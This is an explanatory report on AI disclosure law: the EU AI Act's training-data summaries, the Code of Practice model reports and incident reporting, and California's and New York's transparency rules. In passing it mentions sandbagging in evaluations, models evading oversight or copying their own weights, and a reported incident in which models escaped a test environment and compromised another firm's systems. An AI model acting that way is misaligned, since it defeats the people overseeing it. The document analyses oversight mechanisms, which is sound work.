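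The documentation's greatest strength is that it is specific, at least about which model it describes. As evidence of authenticity, the form suggests a secure hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the model's files. Changing even one parameter would almost certainly produce a different code. An official who has the files can recalculate the hash and confirm that they are the ones the provider documented, without trusting the provider's word. Almost every other entry on the form is the provider's own account. The hash doesn't show how the provider trained the model or whether the model is safe, and only someone with the files can use it. For a model that customers reach online, the form suggests a web address instead. The AI Office can use the address to find the model, but not to check whether the provider has changed it since writing the documentation.

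## What does the public summary of training data show?

The technical file is confidential, but providers must publish a summary of the content they used to train each general-purpose model they release in the EU. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires this summary to be "sufficiently detailed". Its main purpose is to help people exercise their rights when their work or personal data may have been used to train a model. For example, a novelist might want to know whether a company used her books, or a website owner might want to know whether it copied his pages after he had opted out.

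Providers must write the summary on a template that the Commission published on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began.

### What the template requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a template with three sections. The first covers the provider, the model, and the amount and type of data, and the second covers the sources of the data. The third covers what the provider did to remove illegal content and to respect copyright opt-outs. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out.

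The provider reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. These ranges are too broad to separate most models. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of the summaries, compared 11 entries and found six in the top range and five in the middle one. xAI's Grok 4.5 was in the same range as an open model with only 3 billion parameters. In the previous section's example, the provider wrote 15 trillion tokens in its confidential file instead of the true 24 trillion, but it would tick the "over 10 trillion" box for either figure.

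A provider must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. If a company trains on 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 books, each 100,000 words long, contains about 27 billion tokens, so the company could describe it in general terms without naming it.

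The template requires providers to list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled themselves, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that it was unclear whether to rank each type of content separately or all of it together, and how to measure size. In a single ranking by file size, a few video sites could push many newspapers off the list.

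The list would leave out 90% of the domains a large company crawled, probably including most personal websites. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used an unlisted domain, but providers can refuse. The list also leaves out pages the company got from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, because the template treats that archive as a public dataset.

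The provider may keep other details secret. For data licensed from rights holders, it has to state only whether it has such agreements and what types of content they cover. It has to name other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known. It never has to disclose individual works or the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

### How companies have responded

At first, most large developers did not use the template. Open Future, a digital-policy think tank, complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major providers were releasing models without meeting even this reduced standard. It quoted the short account of training data in Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro.

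For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for all available summaries in January 2026. They found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored all five documents against 242 criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on each and more weight to important criteria. They combined the scores into one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

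The Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. In its document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), posted on 7 August. Later that month, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that many developers had given only brief information or none. The Commission had contacted those that had not published a summary, and was also asking more than 30 companies about copyright.

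By early December, the group's tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. Fourteen of the 46 were Google's. The best grades went mostly to small or open developers, such as the French company Pleias. The best-known companies did worse:

| Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
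| Pleias | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | C | C |
| Anthropic | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The figure of 46 is preliminary. One summary can cover several models if their training content is the same, so some of the missing documents may not be legally required. The researchers also graded optional fields as if they were compulsory, so a company can lose marks for omitting something the template lets it omit. They had no access to the training data, so an A doesn't show that a summary is true.

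### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and carries the date 2 September 2026, the day before the model reached the EU market. OpenAI ticked the largest size range for text, images, audio and video. Its answers about sources give outsiders little to work with:

| Source | OpenAI's answer | What an outsider can check |
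|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, with no version or dates | Whether a page is in one of the archive's snapshots, but not whether OpenAI used that snapshot |
| Licensed data | Neither yes nor no; partnerships "may include" access to private archives | Nothing |
| Other private datasets | Yes, from unnamed third parties | Nothing |
| Crawled websites | The crawler GPTBot; March 2013 to May 2026; categories of site | Whether GPTBot visited a site, from that site's own logs |
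| Users | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | A user's own privacy settings |
| Other AI models | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | The published summaries of the named models, where they exist |

Someone who runs a recipe website can search her server logs for GPTBot and compare the visitor's IP address with those OpenAI publishes. If she had disallowed GPTBot in robots.txt, the standard file for crawler instructions, the logs would show whether it fetched her pages anyway. She can also look for her pages in Common Crawl. But OpenAI filters what it collects, so she can't tell whether any of her recipes ended up in the training data.

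She could have learned this from the list of top domains, since it covers only sites whose content the provider used for training. But OpenAI named no websites where the template requires that list. It wrote that the most relevant domains include "legal and government resources", "region-specific portals" and a few other categories. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and fine it if not, so it can act against this omission more easily than against a false statement about the data.

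A novelist learns even less than the website owner. OpenAI says it used a US government list of piracy sites as "a signal" when deciding which domains to exclude. She cannot find out which sites it excluded, or whether her novel entered the training data from another source.

A researcher can at least look for inconsistencies. In its EU summary, OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure under Californian law dates the start of its data collection to around 2018. Both dates could be right if the older material came from someone else's archive, but the EU summary doesn't explain the difference.

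The answers about user data are also confusing. OpenAI ticked "No" to using people's interactions with "the AI model", then wrote that it may use ChatGPT conversations to train its models, including GPT-6 Astra. The "No" may refer only to interactions with Astra itself, which was not yet on the market, but someone who read only that answer would wrongly think OpenAI had ruled out training Astra on user conversations.

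It is also unclear which versions the summary describes. OpenAI applies its statements about types and quantities of data to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", although under the Commission's notice a shared summary should specify each version it covers. Much of the wording is older than the model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content* for GPT-5.2 has the same sentence about Common Crawl, with only the model's name changed.

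### California's AB 2013

California has a separate law on training data, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to Californians, including free ones and those released since the start of 2022, whatever the size of the developer. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems.

Developers must post a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and when the developer collected them. Unlike the EU template, the law directly requires developers to disclose whether the data include copyrighted material and personal information. But it does not prescribe a form or require a list of domains. It also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

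The first disclosures were vague. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that Google had published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including advertising, YouTube and Gemini. Google did acknowledge that it might be training on copyrighted data and consumer information. The paper concluded that none of the disclosures it examined was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

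xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* records. The company argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that its terms are too vague, and that making xAI reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, replies that the law requires facts that help consumers choose between products, which he calls "classic commercial speech" in a filing that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes. US courts generally give governments more room to regulate commercial speech than other kinds.

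Judge Jesus Bernal provisionally agreed with the state on that point. On 4 March 2026 he refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and until then developers must keep publishing.

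### Trade secrets and individual works

Rights holders and AI companies were already arguing over how much to disclose about training data when Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described that data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Rights holders need to know which works a company used before they can ask for payment or bring a claim. Companies reply that good data is expensive to find and that a detailed list would let competitors use what they found. In the California case, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

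The Commission's compromise satisfied few of those who wanted more detail. Open Future had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* called the final template watered down. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* called the template's practical value for rights holders uncertain. The Commission defends the template by arguing that the Act calls for a summary, which its recitals describe as "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed".

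The case for secrecy is strongest for the proportions of the data mix and the filtering methods, which a company may have spent a lot of money working out. The template already protects both. The case is weaker for crawled domains, since every site owner can see the crawler visit. A complete ranking of domains would still show competitors which sites a company found most valuable, but answering individual requests would reveal much less. A yes or no for her own domain would give the recipe writer most of what she needs. She would still have to take the company's word for it, and the Commission has left this service voluntary.

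More detail about a dataset's contents would still not answer every question. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the laws leave out the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset. A researcher studying bias, for instance, may care more about what a company filtered out, and why, than about which forums it crawled.

The AI Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work, so a rights holder who wants a definite answer may have to go to court. Even in court, companies' accounts can be hard to believe. In a copyright case against it, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. At a hearing in September 2026, the judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

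## What must providers of the most capable models report to the AI Office?

For models with systemic risk, the AI Act adds duties that address the harm a model could do, which the technical file and the training summary don't cover. The Code of Practice turns these duties into a series of reports, most of which go to the AI Office. A company can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to read any of them.

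### What the Act itself requires

Article 55(1), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, gives providers of the most capable models four duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they must protect the model and the hardware that holds it. They must also "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

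Section 2 of Annex XI to the EU AI Act adds three items to the technical file. The most important is a detailed description of how the provider evaluated the model, including the results, criteria, metrics, and method for finding the model's limitations. Where applicable, the provider must also describe its adversarial testing and its adaptations of the model, such as fine-tuning, and explain how the system's software components fit together.

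The AI Office still sees this file only on request, and Article 55 requires providers to report unprompted only on serious incidents. The requirement to report on a model's safety at release, which is central to the European system, comes from the Code. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, can therefore comply with the law without writing such a report, though the Code probably still matters to it in practice. The Commission draws on the Code when it assesses the alternatives that non-signatories choose, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

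### The safety framework

The first record is a safety framework that covers the whole company. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires it to explain how the company assesses systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers of dangerous ability and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

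The company must always set tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For other risks, such as those to privacy or democratic processes, the company may use different criteria if tiers don't fit.

The company has to apply its criteria with a safety margin. The margin should allow for a model that becomes more capable after testing, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and users who get round the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. The imaginary company from the section on the Navy set its threshold at 60% on a virology test, and its model scored 53%. With a 5-point margin, the company would treat the tier as reached at 55% and the model would pass, but with a 10-point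 margin the cutoff would be 50% and the model would need extra safeguards.

In the framework, the company also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, discussed these estimates at a meeting. Forecasts are unusually easy to check if someone keeps them. If a company expected to reach a tier in 2029 and reached it in 2027, the AI Office would have a reason to doubt the company's next estimate, and perhaps to ask for a wider safety margin.

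Some frameworks let the company change its approach to safety if competitors release dangerous models first, on the reasoning that one more such model adds little to the existing risk. CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the taskforce discussed these "marginal-risk clauses" in July 2026, and that the AI Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Even with that advice, a safety standard that can change when a competitor acts is much less firm than a fixed one.

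A company may have more than one framework. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with the Code and with Californian law. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages severe risks, and includes internal practices that go further than the law requires. An official who checks OpenAI against the newer document may therefore miss some of the company's internal commitments.

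The company must confirm the framework, meaning complete its internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation. If a company notifies the Commission on 1 June 2026 and plans to release its model on 1 October, it must confirm the framework by 29 June and the AI Office must have the copy by 6 July at the latest, almost three months before release.

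At least every 12 months after release, the company must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. This assessment could be one of the most revealing documents in the system, but the Code requires the company to send the AI Office only the framework and its updates, so the Office would probably have to ask for the assessment.

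### What goes into a Model Report

The framework sets out general rules, and the Model Report applies them to one model. A report occasionally covers several models, when the company's work on one can't be understood without the others. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the chapter list what the report must contain.

The report starts by describing the model's architecture, training, capabilities and tendencies, and how it differs from the company's other models. The company must list the versions it is releasing or using and explain how their risks and safeguards differ. It must also state whether it uses the model to develop, supervise or evaluate other models. Unlike the form for the technical file, the report has to cover how the company wants the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, which instructions take priority, what it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing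 instructions it receives before a user types anything). An official with an ordinary account could check some of this in an afternoon by asking the model for things it should refuse.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to give its reasons for going ahead. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. It must also set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail.

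That last requirement makes a company's assurance much easier for an official to test. A company might argue that its model is safe to release because filters block nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. That argument would fail if someone published a reliable way past the filters. If the company has written down that condition and such a method appears, it has reason to reassess the model and update the report, and it cannot easily claim later that it could not have foreseen the problem. The Navy's rule on repairs that disturb a certified joint works in a similar way. A company can still weaken the requirement by choosing conditions that are vague or very unlikely.

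Measure 7.3 requires the company to provide "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", including unfavorable ones. For each evaluation, the company must describe the tasks, the scoring, how it tried to bring out the model's full ability, and how the scores compare with those of other versions and, where possible, of people. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks from the model at its most capable. Finally, it must describe each safeguard and its limitations, the measures against theft, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

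The risk estimate can be much less detailed than these results. The company must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it may do so in words. The Code's examples include a risk score of "moderate", and a probability of "unlikely" combined with an impact of "high". Two companies could both write "moderate" and mean risks that differ a hundredfold. Precise probabilities might be no better, because nobody knows much about the chance of an AI-assisted attack, but others can at least dispute a specific estimate such as "1 to 3% a year".

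Under Measure 7.4, the company attaches any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or justifies not having used an outside evaluator. Measure 7.5 covers discoveries that affect more than one model, such as a new training method that makes powerful models much cheaper, or signs that a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. A regulator that receives these reports from every major developer could notice a trend before any one company reports it as a danger.

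### Delivery and updates

Providers must give the AI Office the full Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. In the example above, the company could send the report on the morning of 1 October and release the model that afternoon.

The Code also allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The company must promptly send an interim report with the information under Measures 7.2 and 7.5. This includes the justification for releasing the model but not the evaluation results, which come under Measure 7.3. For the model released on 1 October, the full report could arrive as late as 22 October, so the public could use the model for three weeks before the AI Office received most of the company's evidence.

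There is a reasonable case for the delay, since companies often finish testing shortly before release and a hurried report may be worse than a late one. The company must still complete its risk assessment before release, so the extra time is for writing it up. But an official cannot confirm from the interim report that the assessment is complete.

After release, the company must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think its justification has been seriously weakened. Such grounds include a defeat condition that has been met, new tools for the model, a serious incident or near miss, or a better testing method that casts doubt on the old results. If the company itself causes the change, for example by training the model further, it must finish the new assessment and updated report before releasing the changed version. Each update includes a changelog with a version number,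 a date and the reasons for the change. The company must get the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

The company's most capable models on the market also need an update at least every six months, even if nothing has obviously gone wrong. The model of 1 October 2026 would need one by 1 April 2027. The company can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. A company that releases a new flagship every few months may seldom write a six-month update, but each new model needs its own report.

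### How good the evaluations must be

The Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour" in the evaluations for a full risk assessment, but not in the quicker tests that companies run at intervals during development. The glossary and Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter divide rigour into three parts.

**Internal validity** means that the result is as scientifically accurate as possible in the test setting and free of errors in method. If a model scores 80% on a chemistry test because the questions and answers were in its training data, the score measures memory instead of skill. The Code suggests using large enough samples, checking that test questions have stayed out of the training data, repeating runs under different conditions, and closely reading what the model wrote.

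**External validity** means that the result fairly indicates what the model would do outside the test. A model's score on a multiple-choice exam about viruses, for example, may be little evidence of whether it could help a beginner grow one in a laboratory. A company can show external validity by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from real conditions.

**Reproducibility** means that someone who uses the same data, code, methods and conditions gets consistent results. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so here it means that a second set of runs should produce a similar score, not identical transcripts.

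The Code gives examples of how a company can show reproducibility. An independent third party can repeat or review the evaluation. The company can securely give the AI Office enough of the test data, code and documentation, along with details of the computing environment and of how it drew out the model's abilities. It can also use publicly available tools, technical standards and interfaces. A company can choose among these methods, which differ greatly in strength. An official who had all the materials and details listed above could rerun a test. A public interface usually gives access only to the model as customers get it, with its safeguards on, so an official could not use that access to repeat a test of the version without them.

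The company must also make a serious effort to bring out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. At a minimum, it has to match the effort and skill of the people who might misuse the model. It should guard against sandbagging, when a model performs below its ability during a test. The evaluators need relevant expertise, enough time and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations.

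A test can satisfy all of this and still be hard to compare with another provider's. GovAI found that biological evaluations differ between providers in their methods, baselines and report formats. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks, and wants companies to link each threshold of ability to a named response. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covering what a test measures, how the company ran it and how the result affected its decisions. Bommasani, who co-led the Code's transparency chapter, co-wrote the paper. The Code covers the same matters but lets each company choose the format.

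### What five random samples can show

The Model Report must include "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation, because scores alone don't show officials how a model behaved. A sample might be a question and its answer, or the full record of a model's attempt to break into a test computer. The company must also include any particular attempts that matter for understanding a risk.

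Suppose a test measures how often a model helps with a cyberattack that it should refuse, and the model fails in 1% of runs. The chance that one random run shows no failure is 0.99, and the chance that five all show none is 0.99^5, or about 0.951. An official who reads the five samples therefore has only a 4.9% chance of seeing the problem. For a 95% chance, the official needs a number of samples n large enough that 0.99^n is at most 0.05:

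n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The official would have to read 299 samples. The numbers depend heavily on how common the failure is:

| True failure rate | Chance that five samples show a failure | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

This assumes the company ran the test many thousands of times. If it ran the test only 400 times and the model failed in four, about 210 samples would be enough.

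Five samples with no failures also rule out very little, since at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Five samples can't confirm a test score either. If three of the five answers are correct, the model's real score could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

Five samples are still useful because they let an official check whether the questions are as hard as the company claims, whether the grading makes sense, and whether the model had the tools it needed. If a software fault ruined half the runs and made the model look harmless, five samples would almost certainly include at least one ruined run. Five is a sensible number for finding frequent faults in the method, but far too few for finding rare and dangerous behaviour.

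The AI Office can ask for more, and the Code then requires the company to supply "a sufficiently large number" of random samples. The Code does not specify that number, but the Office can use the arithmetic to choose it.

A harder problem is that the company draws the samples. It could draw several sets of five and send the one that looks best, and the Office could not tell from the transcripts. The Office could prevent this by first asking for a numbered list of all the runs, with a secure hash of each transcript, and then choosing which transcripts the company must send. The Code does not require this.

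### The supporting file

The company also keeps a file that is more detailed than the Model Report and gives it to the AI Office only on request. Measure 10.1 of the chapter requires detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, its safeguards, and, as far as the company knows, how AI systems use it. This largely covers the extra items in Annex XI. The company must keep the file up to date and retain it for at least 10 years after the model reaches the market.

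The company must also keep track of the main decisions in its risk assessment and its reasons for choosing particular methods. It doesn't have to collect this information in one place until the Office asks for it. That saves paperwork, but someone may have to piece together the account of a disputed decision from emails, chat messages and meeting notes years later, after the outcome is known, whereas a submarine's waiver is part of the evidence from the day an engineer approves it.

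### Incident reports

A company sets out its expectations in a Model Report and describes what happened in an incident report. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.

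The time for the first report depends on the kind of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. A company has longer to report a death than a stolen model, possibly because thieves can use or copy a stolen model within hours, while working out whether a chatbot contributed to a death can take time.

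The first report on an incident gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, what material exists on its involvement, and what the company has done in response. It also includes any action the company recommends to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must add a root cause analysis covering what the model produced, the inputs that led to it, any safeguards that failed, and related patterns, such as earlier near misses.

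An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so the company's own actions largely determine when the root-cause analysis is due. The four-weekly updates partly offset this, because they let the AI Office see when a case is taking a long time. If the company doesn't yet have some of the information, it must note in its report what is missing.

The Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is sensible because companies that feared it was would have a reason to decide that an incident was not serious.

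A company must file an incident report only if an event meets the definition of a serious incident. A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, may require the company to review its framework or update its Model Report, but it does not require a separate incident report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of another company's systems, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

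Companies must keep their incident records for at least five years from the date of the record or of the incident, whichever is later. That is half as long as they must keep the model's documentation. If the model of 1 October 2026 contributed to an incident in March 2027, the company could delete that month's records in March 2032, more than four years before it could delete the model's documentation. An investigator looking for a slow pattern of similar accidents might then find the model's specifications but no records of its early incidents.

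According to one of the Code's recitals, relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so companies need to start recording beforehand. The same reasoning would support keeping incident records for longer.

### Discretion and lighter duties

Companies decide much of what the AI Office sees. They set their own tiers, acceptance criteria and safety margins, and judge which evaluations are relevant. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that many of these seemingly technical decisions are value judgements. Her clearest example is how to score a model's refusal to answer in a capability test. OpenAI counted refusals by GPT-6 Astra as successes, assuming the model could have done the task.

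How a company counts refusals can decide which risk tier a model falls into. Suppose a model answers 170 of 400 questions correctly, gets 130 wrong, and refuses the other 100. It scores 67.5% if refusals count as successes, about 57% if they are left out, and 42.5% if they count as failures. With a threshold at 60%, only the first method puts the model in the dangerous tier. OpenAI uses that more cautious method, but the Code does not require it.

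The Model Report must describe how the company scored each test, but the AI Office may not learn why the company chose that method or what other methods would have shown. Martino Lena wants the Office to keep a public list of the points at which companies make such judgements, and to have each company explain its choice at every point. Companies would remain free to choose, and the Office could compare them. This seems more realistic than a single set of pass marks, which the science does not yet support.

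Some models also face lighter requirements. Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and there is no other reason to expect more risk. The company must justify this in the Model Report. It then does not need external evaluators, and if the comparison holds for every systemic risk, it does not need to provide six-month updates.

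This avoids much duplicate work on minor variants, but the reference model may have had little scrutiny. Any model that reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without having had a Model Report, as long as the company knows enough about it and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The Code also lets companies disregard small increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk. It is less clear whether a model that qualified through such a comparison can be the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without a full set of tests.

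Small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies may give less detail in their Model Reports to the extent that their size and capacity require. Few companies may need this allowance. The chairs wrote, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had drafted the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, which would make the allowance matter more because a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large firm's.

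The public may see none of what companies report to the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Models classed as similarly safe need no published summary. Many companies publish long system cards anyway, but those are separate documents, and readers cannot tell what the confidential Model Reports add.

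### Putting the five questions to the Model Report

The report does well on the first question, whether the claim is specific. The company must list the model's versions, explain how they differ, and compare their scores. An official can then see if the company tested one version and released another.

The AI Office usually has the company's tiers before the model is released, which makes it hard to invent a threshold afterwards. But the company may well have started testing before it confirms its framework, and it can change the framework later. The rule that it must confirm the framework two weeks before release does not mention updates, so a company could argue that it may raise a threshold on 30 September, release its model on 1 October and tell the Office by 7 October. The changelog would show the change and its date, so the Office could at least ask what the scores were on 29 September.

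The Code's weakest point is that the chapter sets no retention period for evaluation transcripts and grades, though companies must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for 10 years. The duty to supply more samples on request implies that a company should keep its transcripts for some time. Stating how long would be much safer, because a company that had kept only the original five samples could not meet a request for 299.

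The AI Office, which is independent of the company, receives the full report, and external evaluators test some models themselves. Whether anyone can repeat a test depends largely on how the company chooses to show that its results are reproducible. The strongest option is to give the Office the data, code and methods, which would come close to the Navy's standard of a verifiable test. If a company only describes its methods, the Office would have to trust its results.

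The framework must describe how the company divides responsibility for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: overseeing the work, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. A company can comply by giving the monitoring role to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not also in charge of research or products. The Navy's SUBSAFE office has similar independence. No executive has to sign the Model Report and certify that it is true. The company approves it under its own procedures, so an official who finds a false result knows which company to pursue but may have to ask who checked it.

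## What must developers publish in California and New York?

The European Model Report is confidential, but most of the safety documents that California and New York require are public. In both states, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, and a transparency report for each frontier model it releases. Both documents can be short, and neither state requires developers to publish test scores or keep the results that support their claims.

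### The safety framework

The enacted text of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters. The most important are the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and the safeguards it applies as a result. Others include its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company, such as the model evading oversight.

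The law sets no standard for any of these approaches. For example, a company could define a threshold without a number, such as "significant help to a novice making a biological weapon", and say that it uses outside assessors when it considers them useful.

Because developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, the promises in them are enforceable. If a company promises two weeks of outside testing for every frontier model and then skips it, the Attorney General can seek a penalty, even if nobody was harmed. This also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove precise promises, since it is much harder to prove that a company failed to "consider outside testing where appropriate" than to prove that it skipped two weeks of promised testing.

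### The shortest lawful transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need a report.

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has to include only seven items. An imaginary start-up, Lantern AI, could publish this:

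- **Website:** the company's web address
- **Contact:** the form on that site
- **Release date:** 12 March 2026
- **Languages:** English, Spanish
- **Output:** text
- **Intended uses:** general assistance
- **Restrictions:** no illegal use

None of these items is a safety result, so a report could be complete without saying whether the model can teach a beginner to grow a dangerous virus. A reader could confirm most of the information in a few minutes by visiting the website and trying the model. The list doesn't include the amount of computation used in training, even though that amount brings the model under the law.

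A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. If Lantern AI grew large enough, it might add: "We assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. It reached none of our thresholds. No outside evaluators took part. We applied our standard safeguards."

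Those four sentences address all four items. A court might decide that they contain too little detail to count as summaries, but the statute doesn't define "summary" or mention scores, sample sizes or methods. A developer may also put the required information in a longer document, such as a system card, and many system cards go well beyond this minimum.

The developer also has some say over when it must publish another report. Its framework must explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need one. A developer that updates a model every few weeks could treat each update as minor, although the updates together might change the model a great deal.

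### Redactions
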